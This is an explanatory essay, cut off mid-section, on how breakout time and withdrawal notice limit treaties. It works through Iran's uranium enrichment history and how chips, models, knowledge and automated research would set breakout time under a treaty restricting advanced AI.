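# Breakout time and withdrawal notice in treaties on advanced AI

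## What breakout time and withdrawal notice are, and why they limit a treaty

Breakout time is the time that a party to a treaty needs to get from what the treaty permits to a capability that the treaty prohibits. Nuclear diplomacy made the term familiar: the 2015 agreement with Iran, for example, aimed to keep Iran about a year away from enough material for a bomb. Withdrawal notice is the time a treaty requires between a party's announcement that it will leave and the day its obligations end. Both set a limit on what a treaty can do, because a treaty protects its parties against a breakout only if they can discover it and answer it before it succeeds. In symbols:

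D + A < B

B is the breakout time, which starts when the party begins to advance, whether openly or in secret. D is the detection time, which runs from the start of a violation until the other parties have evidence they accept. A is the response time, which runs from that moment until an action stops the violation or offsets it, for instance by restoring the lead that the violator was about to erase. The response window, B minus A, is the longest that detection can take and still be useful.

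The United States has long applied much the same test. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report to Congress, American officials have judged a treaty "effectively verifiable" when they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to respond and offset the threat. That standard tolerates small violations, as well as slow detection of large ones that develop slowly.

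The definition of D requires "evidence they accept", which can come long after the first suspicious satellite image. Woolf describes the judgment that a party has broken a treaty as essentially political, since the data nearly always leave some doubt and leaders must decide whether the doubtful activity is significant. Perry (1977), in *Breakout Warning*, a once-secret RAND study for the US arms control agency, gives the example of the Soviet Union starting to build many launch platforms for a missile that nobody could identify. The sight of them alone would not necessarily have prompted a major American reaction.

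### A worked example

Suppose a party needs 12 months to reach the prohibited capability, inspectors need 5 months to produce accepted evidence, and the other parties need 4 months to act on it. The response takes effect after 9 months, three months before the breakout would succeed. Subtracting the 4 months needed to act from the 12 leaves a response window of 8 months, of which the inspectors use 5.

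Now suppose B falls to 6 months, perhaps because the party has lawfully bought more equipment or its engineers have found a more efficient method. The inspectors have the same staff and instruments, and still need 5 months to detect a violation. The response therefore still arrives in month 9, three months after the violator gains the capability. The treaty no longer works, even though cheating has not increased. To repair it, the parties would have to detect a violation in under 2 months, respond in under 1 month, or raise B above 9 months.

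A long breakout time can also make up for poor inspection. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, especially before the 1990s, focused on the facilities that states declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Yet people other than the inspectors discovered the weapons programmes behind those sites, or governments abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. This record is better evidence for the value of slow breakout than for the quality of the inspections, but an abandoned programme doesn't show that detection would have come in time.

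American negotiators also relied on breakout being slow. Perry reports that when the United States agreed to limit strategic arms, it assumed that the Soviet Union could not hide a breakout long enough, or well enough, to gain real dominance. Developing and deploying a new intercontinental missile took four to eight years, which left ample room for D and A. Perry was less comfortable about the cruise and mobile missiles that came next, which would probably take less time to develop and be easier to deploy. He judged the existing means of detecting a breakout to be less than adequate.

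### Three routes to the prohibited capability

A party can violate the treaty openly, violate it in secret, or withdraw lawfully and then advance its AI. These routes differ in how the other parties learn of the advance and how much warning they get. N stands for the notice period.

| Route | How the others learn of it | Warning before the capability exists | The treaty protects if |
|---|---|---|---|
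| Open violation | They see it at once | B | A < B |
| Secret violation | Inspectors or spies find it after D | B − D | D + A < B |
| Withdrawal after full compliance | The party announces it | N + B | A < N + B |

In the second case of the worked example, where B is 6 months, an open violation still fails because the response takes 4 months, leaving 2 months to spare. The breakout succeeds only if the violator conceals it. A violator can also combine concealment with open violation. Perry contrasted a protracted, low-profile breakout with an abrupt, obvious one, and thought the first would probably lead into the second, with quiet preparation followed by sudden large-scale deployment.

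When a party withdraws openly, the others learn of it from an announcement and don't have to detect it. Most arms control treaties allow withdrawal, usually through a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. North Korea invoked such a clause to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the leaver keeps its obligations until the notice expires, and only then begins to advance, the others have the notice period plus the breakout time (N + B), counted from the day of the announcement. With a notice period of 3 months and a breakout time of 6, they have 9 months, well over the 4 they need.

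The calculation changes if the withdrawing party has already worked in secret for 5 months before giving notice and has 1 month of work left. If it stops work during the notice period and finishes afterwards, the others get 4 months of warning, slightly less than they need. If it continues in secret during the notice period, they get 1 month, and the notice period adds nothing. A notice period therefore adds its full length to the warning only where inspectors can confirm that the party giving notice has complied and is still complying, so the withdrawal clause does depend on D.

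Some parties can shorten their breakout time without breaking any rule. A threshold actor, meaning a state or developer that already has most of what the dangerous capability requires, may have a short breakout time on the day it signs.

### What a treaty on advanced AI would limit

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, their presidents agreed that people should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

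None of this limits what either country may build. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the September dialogue and its incident-reporting channel have no enforcement or verification, and declines to count them as arms control. The Chinese account of the November meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions coordination on safety risks and human control of AI but no limits. There also appears to be no binding agreement between any other states to restrict frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

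In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, published a draft agreement, which MIRI's *Summary* describes. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The draft would bind the United States and China first and other countries later, and it would restrict compute, research and capability at the same time.

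Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, measured in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The draft would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24, with a lower ceiling of 10^23 for further training of an existing model. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP each, over ten times the draft's ceiling. Owners of any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. The draft would also control or prohibit research on more efficient chips, on training spread across many sites, and on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Its first article forbids developing or deploying superintelligence.

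The danger lies in the capability, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can measure how close a laboratory is to superintelligence. Most of the draft therefore restricts the means of building it, and B is the time a party needs to get from the permitted means to the forbidden capability. MIRI acknowledges that this gap is not fixed, because better algorithms and hardware lower the amount of compute that a dangerous system needs. The draft therefore also restricts research and provides for a technical body to revise the thresholds. If both measures failed, breakout time could fall while the FLOP ceiling stayed the same, much as in the second half of the worked example.

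### Whether AI has a decisive threshold

Breakout time is measured to an endpoint, which for Iran was having enough material for one nuclear weapon. Writers on AI usually take the endpoint to be a decisive capability, meaning one that lets whoever gets it first gain an advantage, or create a danger, that others can no longer reverse. Those who treat superintelligence as decisive do so for two different reasons.

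MIRI's reason is that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. It holds that such a system would threaten every state wherever it was created, so it hardly matters who builds one first.

The other reason is dominance. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, presents the argument that the country that loses the race will at best live under the winner's domination and at worst be destroyed in a one-sided war, though the essay rejects the conclusion people draw from this. Lonergan quotes President Trump's similar claim that "whoever wins AI wins."

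A lead of a few months could matter this much because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, illustrates the effect with an invented scenario, whose numbers it presents as assumptions. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the second half of that progress takes only about 3 months. If progress does speed up in this way, a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability near the top.

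Gan also gives the clearest reason for doubt. His condition for a safe pause is the one at the head of this section, with catch-up time in place of B. The detection delay plus the delay in acting must be less than the catch-up time, which is how long a follower advancing in secret needs to reach the paused leader's level. The model treats being overtaken as losing the strategic position, but Gan points out that it does not prove this loss. In his scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day catches up with the paused leader after 12 months. If the leader waits out the full 36-month pause and then restarts, it still reaches the top milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower can no longer borrow the leader's ideas and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed.

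So whether the same breakout succeeds depends on what counts as success. B is 12 months if a temporary lead is enough to do irreversible harm, but this follower never breaks out if all that matters is who reaches the top first. Lonergan lists military gains from AI in intelligence analysis, targeting, command and control, and back-office work. These gains could accumulate one by one, so her account also fits gradual progress at least as well as a single threshold. A treaty might then face several breakout times, one for each capability that its parties fear. None of this would reassure someone who accepts MIRI's argument from danger, since they think the leader reaching the top is as bad as the follower reaching it.

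Treaty drafters have to choose an endpoint before this dispute is settled. If they choose an early one, breakout time is short and inspections must be fast and intrusive. A later endpoint makes the treaty easier to verify, but it ignores whatever a rival could do with a temporary lead.

### Why honest parties have the same problem

This arithmetic matters for parties that mean to comply as well as for cheats. As Wagman (2026) puts it in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint makes sense for a country only if it is confident enough that its rival is under restraint too.

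The severity of the problem depends on what each side wants. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares AI competition to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Both prefer the stag, but each will settle for a rabbit if he suspects the other is about to, so mistrust alone can ruin the hunt. Gan assumes a harsher game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best if it advances and its rival fails to respond. Without monitoring, each country then does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is rational for each side. Even if they are right, each side still has to believe that the other will stay in the treaty.

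The Lawfare essay argues that a closer contest strengthens the case for a truce, because two powers that obtain transformative AI at about the same time keep the existing balance between them. This is a persuasive reason to want a treaty, but a close contest can also make one harder to keep. Gan finds that the more alike two rivals are, the less time each has to answer a secret advance by the other. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides' acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for agreement.

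Suppose two rivals are threshold actors, each 2 months from the decisive capability, under a treaty that requires 1 month's notice of withdrawal. Each would need 4 months to organize an action that stops the other. If one announces that it is leaving, the other has 3 months of warning, which is one month too few. Even if neither has cheated or wants to leave, each knows it is safe only as long as the other stays, so a rumour of withdrawal gives it a reason to leave first. A notice period of 3 months would raise the warning to 5 months and remove that reason, provided each side could check that the other was making no progress toward the capability during the notice period.

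## How breakout time is calculated: Iran's uranium enrichment

Governments and inspectors have calculated uranium breakout times for decades, and Iran is the case they have studied most. To work out how soon a country could have enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, analysts need to know how much a bomb requires, how much work remains to produce it, and how fast the country's machines can do that work.

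### The quantity that counts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, calls this amount a "significant quantity". Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and for plutonium it is 8 kilograms. Both figures allow for unavoidable losses during manufacturing.

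If a significant quantity goes missing, how quickly inspectors need to notice depends on what form it was in.

| Material | Time to convert it into bomb components | IAEA goal for detecting its diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| The same materials inside irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
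| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals in the right-hand column, which the IAEA set out in the glossary's 2001 edition, follow the rule that detection should take about as long as conversion. The conversion times pessimistically assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the processes and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The agency may allow itself longer in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

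These goals are lax by the condition D + A < B, because they let detection take as long as conversion, or longer in the case of metal, which leaves none of the conversion time for a response. Besides converting the material, a state as well prepared as the IAEA assumes would need only to transport it and assemble the device. There is time to respond mainly because most states are much less prepared.

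### Remaining work divided by capacity

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. Enrichment raises the share, usually in centrifuges. Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, explains the standard measure of the effort, called separative work, as the number of centrifuges multiplied by the power of each and by the time they run. Turning this around gives the breakout time:

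Breakout time = remaining enrichment work ÷ enrichment capacity

Capacity is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the work each does in a year. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated Iran's breakout time for several cases in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015). Iran then had about 9,000 centrifuges running, which would have needed six to seven months to produce one bomb's worth from natural uranium. Switching on the roughly 9,000 idle centrifuges as well would have cut the time to about three months. Iran could also have cut it to about three months without more centrifuges by starting from its large stock of uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent. With all the centrifuges running and the enriched stock as the starting material, the time would have been four to six weeks.

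A stock of slightly enriched uranium saves so much time because most of the work comes at the beginning. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, raising the uranium-235 share to 4 percent means removing about 825 of the other 993 atoms, which leaves 168. At 20 percent, 28 are left, and at 60 percent, about 5. The effort follows the same pattern, though it is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed.

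Published figures for the share of work already done agree fairly well. For uranium enriched to about 4 percent, Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* (2015) gives 60 to 70 percent, and the figures in the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* work out to 63 percent for a slightly lower level. For 20 percent enrichment, the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) gives about 90 percent. For 60 percent enrichment, Goldston gives 99 percent and Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) gives 97 percent, partly because Holdren assumes a slightly purer final product.

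Suppose a plant needs exactly 12 months to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium. If its owner has enough material at a higher level to start from, the same plant needs much less:

| Enrichment of the starting material | Share of the work already done | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7 percent) | None | 12 months |
| About 4 percent | 60–70 percent | 3.5–5 months |
| 20 percent | About 90 percent | About 5 weeks |
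| 60 percent | 97–99 percent | 4–11 days |

The enrichment level therefore understates a country's progress toward weapons-grade uranium, which is enriched to 90 percent. By the time uranium reaches 20 percent, nine tenths of the work is done.

### How the 2015 deal lengthened breakout time

In April 2015, the White House's summary of the coming agreement, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the agreement would extend it to at least a year for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of the oldest model, and use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It would also reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, and for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent.

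Limiting Iran to fewer and older centrifuges reduced its enrichment capacity, while limiting its uranium stock increased the work remaining to make a bomb. Because 300 kilograms at 3.67 percent is far too little for a bomb, Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium and repeat the laborious early part of enrichment. Neither limit would have been enough alone. According to a Belfer Center policy brief written while the deal was in force, Iran's breakout time would drop to half a year without any new centrifuges if it kept the surplus it was producing, around 100 kilograms a month.

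This also let the negotiators trade one limit against another. In a press briefing reproduced in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)* (2015), an American official said that every package had to satisfy the "fundamental redline" on breakout, so a concession on one limit required a tighter limit elsewhere. Each of the six powers negotiating with Iran modeled breakout time separately, and the official said they got "remarkably similar results".

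Outside experts could not check those models, and some doubted the result. Heinonen calculated that breakout would take nine months with the roughly 6,500 centrifuges mentioned in press reports during the talks, or seven to eight months if Iran kept 500 kilograms of enriched stock. At the same rate, the 5,060 centrifuges in the final deal would take between eleven and twelve months starting from natural uranium, and somewhat less with the permitted stock. The official estimate of one year was therefore plausible, but it left little margin under Heinonen's assumptions.

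Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, objected that Iran would keep about 14,000 spare centrifuges in storage and would surely use them in a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* (2015) says that Iran would want to use them, but that installing them takes a long time. During its fastest expansion, Iran added about 5,000 centrifuges in one year and 6,000 in the next, and inspectors would surely notice an attempt to install thousands more.

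### Why the negotiators chose a year

*What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the one-year target to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as President Obama's adviser on weapons of mass destruction. Samore thought the administration would settle for a year, which would give it more than enough time to destroy the enrichment plant. By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was calling a year the minimum.

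The official explanation for the one-year target was thin. According to PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), an opinion column hostile to the talks, a reporter asked a senior American official why the target wasn't nine months or fifteen. The official first said it was hard to remember because the decision was so old, then cited a secret model and classified calculations. But a model of enrichment can only be used to calculate which limits produce a one-year breakout time, not whether a year is enough, which depends on D and A.

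Heinonen calculates the required breakout time by adding the time needed to detect a violation to the time needed to respond. He estimated that the IAEA would detect an open violation within about two weeks, and that its governing board would need another week or two to act. If Iran concealed the violation, analyzing samples in the laboratory and following up would take at least three months. A breakout time of 12 months would then leave at most nine months for the response.

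Whether nine months is enough depends on the response. Chin and Lincy argue that new sanctions could not take hold within a year, so the target relied on the threat of military force, though its supporters rarely admitted this. Crisis Group, an organization that works to prevent wars, pointed out that American forces in the Persian Gulf could strike within days, so it made little difference whether Iran was 6, 12 or 24 months from a bomb. The main value of a year is therefore that it gives governments time to confirm the evidence and try diplomacy before they decide whether to use force.

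### From a year to a week

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran continued to comply for about a year, and in January 2019 the US Director of National Intelligence still put its breakout time at about 12 months. From mid-2019, Iran exceeded one limit after another, usually telling the IAEA in advance. In February 2020, *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, an independent analysis by Albright and Burkhard, estimated breakout time at 3.8 months. By June, according to the Arms Control Association, estimates ranged from three to six months, as Iran had accumulated over a tonne of low-enriched uranium and was running several hundred advanced centrifuges.

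Breakout time fell most steeply after Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. In March 2022, a State Department official said that Iran might need as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "probably less than one week". By then, inspectors who took the full month allowed by the IAEA's detection goal for highly enriched uranium would have been far too slow, however quickly governments responded.

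Returning to the deal's limits would not have restored the full year of breakout time, even if Iran had shipped out its uranium and dismantled its centrifuges. American officials told the Congressional Research Service that Iran had learned too much from running advanced centrifuges. Under the deal, they had expected Iran to use its older, less efficient machines in a breakout, but by then it could build and run better ones.

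Since Israel and the United States attacked the country's nuclear sites in June 2025, outsiders have had no reliable way to calculate Iran's breakout time. The formula requires the remaining enrichment work and Iran's enrichment capacity, and inspectors had supplied most of the evidence for both. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and it is not publicly known how many centrifuges survived or how much of the enriched uranium Iran can reach. Holdren concludes that it is impossible to say how long Iran would now need.

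### Criticisms of the measure

Critics often complain that breakout time leaves out the time needed to build the weapon. In 2015, American intelligence agencies estimated that building it would take Iran a year, and that Iran could do this while it enriched the uranium, so the total would also be about a year. By 2022, breakout time had fallen to a week, but the State Department still estimated that building the weapon would take about a year, so the total had barely changed. Other estimates of the time needed to build the weapon range from two years, in a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020, to the "several months" that the top American general gave Congress in 2023. The Arms Control Association warns that confusing breakout time with the time needed to get a weapon can make the danger seem more immediate than it is, and help to justify a military strike.

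The usual defense of focusing on enrichment is that outsiders can measure it better than any other stage. Lincy and Milhollin (2025) point out in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* that enrichment takes large plants and is probably the hardest step, whereas a small laboratory can make many of a weapon's other components. Once a country has the material, others may not be able to tell how close it is to a weapon. This is a good reason for a treaty to set its limits on enrichment, but anyone deciding how urgently to respond also needs an estimate of how long the remaining steps would take.

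Critics also thought it unrealistic to count the time to a single bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* argues that Iran was very unlikely to risk everything for one untested weapon, and that preparing several would take longer and make discovery more likely. This argument was strong in 2015, when each additional bomb would have required months of work. It was much weaker by June 2025, when Lincy and Milhollin estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week and for eight in less than two weeks.

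Analysts and officials disagree about which enrichment level should count as the endpoint. In *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) argued that a country can make a nuclear explosive from uranium enriched to 60 percent, so Iran had already broken out once it had enough of that material. Officials who estimated the time needed to produce weapons-grade uranium still put it at a week or more.

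Most estimates describe a worst case. They assume that the centrifuges run continuously, few break, and the operators make no mistakes. Lincy and Milhollin call their own result a theoretical minimum. Underestimating breakout time is reasonable when designing a treaty, because a breakout that takes longer than expected leaves more time to respond, but these estimates are a worse basis for deciding whether to attack.

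Breakout time also measures a country's capability, not its intentions. Crisis Group noted in 2015 that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years without leading it to build a weapon. Ten years later, when breakout time was under a week, American intelligence still assessed that Iran was not building one. These cases show that a short breakout time does not by itself cause a breakout. The measure is still useful because a government can decide to build a weapon faster than it can install thousands of centrifuges, and limits on capacity still constrain it after that decision.

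The most serious weakness is that the deal's one-year figure applied only to the plants Iran had declared, while the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Lincy and Milhollin observe that no country has ever diverted material from inspected sites and raced to a bomb, probably because doing so would risk discovery and an attack on those sites. Long breakout times at declared plants may have helped deter this, but they also give a government determined to build a bomb a reason to use secret sites.

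American officials replied in the White House's *Background Press Call on the Iran Framework Negotiations* (2015) that the deal also provided for inspections along the whole supply chain, from uranium mines onward, which would reveal missing material and so point to a hidden plant. The first of the two Brookings essays discusses breakout only for the declared programme, but the second uses the same reasoning to defend keeping the spare centrifuges in storage. It argues that if Iran had destroyed them, it would have demanded factories to make replacements, and a large legal industry would have made illegal production harder to spot.

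The limits on declared plants kept Iran's stock small and its centrifuges old, which also made any secret plant slower, larger and easier to find. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that a hidden plant with 3,000 second-generation centrifuges would cover about twice the area of an ice-hockey rink and need four months to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, starting from natural uranium. If Iran could bring in some of its uranium already enriched to 20 or 60 percent, the time would fall to days or weeks.

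Colin Kahl, writing for CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed that a country has a breakout capability when it can produce enough material for a bomb in less time than others need to detect the effort and respond. A country could meet this definition by producing the material very quickly or by hiding the effort well. Estimates of Iran's breakout time cover only the production time, and only at declared sites. From February 2021, Iran denied the IAEA the data the agency had been collecting at centrifuge factories, so by the time the official estimate fell to one week, inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran might have elsewhere.

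## What determines breakout time for advanced AI

Analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time because they knew roughly how much enrichment work remained and how fast the centrifuges could do it. Nobody can yet make the same calculation for advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists about 400 open questions, including how long an actor would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability, depending on where it starts.

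Breakout time depends on five inputs: the chips a party holds or can quickly get, the best model it already has, its knowledge of how to train better ones, its skilled staff, and how much its AI systems speed up its research. A violator has to gather enough chips, work out how to build the system, and train it, though some of these steps can overlap. Chips matter at every stage, and inspectors can measure them better than any other input.

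### Chips and training time

The time needed to train a model is easy to calculate once the amount of compute is known:

Training time = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so their useful speed is lower than their rated speed. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 FLOP and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100. 100,000 chips deliver 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it takes about 290 days.

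| Compute required | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 50 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 500 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 5,000 years |

MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. A violator with one hidden cluster of that size would need five years to reach even the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The limit is much less effective against a government that controls a large lawful facility. Because the draft lets people keep using existing models, monitored facilities could hold many chips, and 100,000 of them would pass the ceiling in seven hours. Inspectors might see this happen but would have no time to respond. The treaty's effectiveness would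 then depend on how far the ceiling is below the decisive capability.

Nobody knows how large that distance is, because nobody knows how much compute a decisive capability needs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full version of the draft, and give it as a reason for setting the ceiling low. By 2025, developers had trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP without producing a decisive capability, so that amount was evidently not enough with the methods of the time. This does little to establish an upper limit on the compute needed. With 100,000 chips, training would take 29 days if the decisive capability needs 10^26 FLOP, but almost eight years if it needs 10^28.

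The compute requirement also falls as methods improve. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a developer can reach the same capability with a tenth of the FLOP, which moves the developer up one row in the table. A party with 10,000 chips that had needed 290 days would now need 29. Inspectors would still count 10,000 chips, and the party would have to give up 9,000 of them to restore the 290 days. Scher and colleagues expect such gains before any agreement comes into force, so a model trained at their ceiling could by then be much more capable than one trained at the same scale in 2025. Some strong models were already close to the ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, only four times the limit.

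The formula covers only the final training run. AI laboratories often use a large part of their compute for experiments, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). A violator that doesn't yet know how to build the system would also need chips for experiments, so it would take longer than the table suggests.

A treaty can count chips reasonably well. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are expensive and specialized, that a frontier training run needs thousands of them, and that production is concentrated in a few places. New chips are therefore easier to track than those already sold. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily news summary, Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that at least two data centres in China had installed advanced Nvidia chips that the United States had not approved for export there.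 In the same week, Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to four countries in Southeast Asia after Washington tightened rules meant to limit Chinese access to data centres abroad. An inventory would therefore have to include both the chips a party owns and those it can rent in other countries.

### The model in hand, knowledge and staff

A violator would usually have an existing model to start from. It could train its best model further, which is often much cheaper than training a new one, or use that model to help with the research. A treaty can require owners to register their models and let inspectors test them, but inspectors can't count the copies, because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a computer file. Once a developer has published the weights, no government can recall them. A treaty therefore can't force anyone who has the chips to run the best published model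 to start from a less advanced one.

Some parties start much further ahead because companies keep their strongest models private for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear when Anthropic's internal models are included, but that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed apart from one jump. Inspectors who judged a party's starting point by its public products would overestimate its breakout time.

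Algorithmic knowledge can't be counted. The MIRI draft would restrict the research that produces it and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. This could slow new discoveries but would not remove what people already know. Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges created the same difficulty, since no agreement could make its engineers forget how to build them. Knowledge can also be stolen. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if an American company soon trained an AI system better at research than any human, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model.

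Staff are easier to count. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A treaty body could register and interview them. But the count would mean less as AI takes over their work. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. The number of chips would then largely determine the effective number of researchers.

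The speed-up from automated research is the hardest input to measure, even with the developer's help. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

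A developer that is 24 months from a decisive capability at the old pace would need about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice the pace, and 8 months at three times the pace. A response that takes 9 months would be in time in the first two cases but too late in the third. Treaty inspectors would probably get less cooperation than METR did.

### Why the remaining distance is not linear

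A better AI model can both reduce the work that remains and speed it up, because its developer can use it to help build the next model. A stock of enriched uranium also reduces the remaining work, but it doesn't make the centrifuges spin faster. Chan and colleagues note that a developer can use a better model this way almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years to have an effect because it depends on factories and data centres.

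Suppose reaching a decisive capability takes four equal steps. At the starting speed, each step would take 6 months, for a total of 24 months, but every completed step doubles the speed of research. The steps therefore take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and about 3 weeks, a little over 11 months in total. If a treaty freezes everyone after the second step, two of the four steps remain. A linear estimate would put the breakout time at 12 months, but it would actually be just over 2 months.

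The enrichment level of uranium is also a misleading guide to progress, but analysts can use physics to convert it exactly into work done, and they have no equivalent method for AI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available scale measures capability in units of constant size, like degrees Celsius for temperature. A one-point gain on a benchmark may represent a small improvement at one level and a large one at another. A model that scores 80 percent has therefore not necessarily covered four fifths of the distance to any given level of capability. The example assumes "equal steps" for simplicity, but inspectors could not measure them.

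| | Uranium enrichment | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | A decisive capability that nobody can yet specify |
| Work remaining | Follows from the quantity and enrichment of the stock | Unknown, and falls as methods improve |
| Capacity | Centrifuges and their output | Chips, staff and the AI systems that help them |
| Effect of progress on capacity | None | Better models speed up research |
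| Removing the stock | Ship the uranium abroad | Delete the weights, if no copies exist |

The fourth row matters most for a treaty. In the Iran deal, negotiators could hold breakout time at about a year by fixing the stock of enriched uranium and the number of centrifuges. Under an AI treaty that fixed the number of chips, breakout time would still fall if researchers kept using better models to find better methods.

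### How fast automated research could go

Chan and colleagues describe the feedback loop in economic terms, with better AI systems amounting to a larger research workforce that produces still better systems. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance between these two effects depends on the returns to research effort, or r. After full automation, progress gradually fades if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

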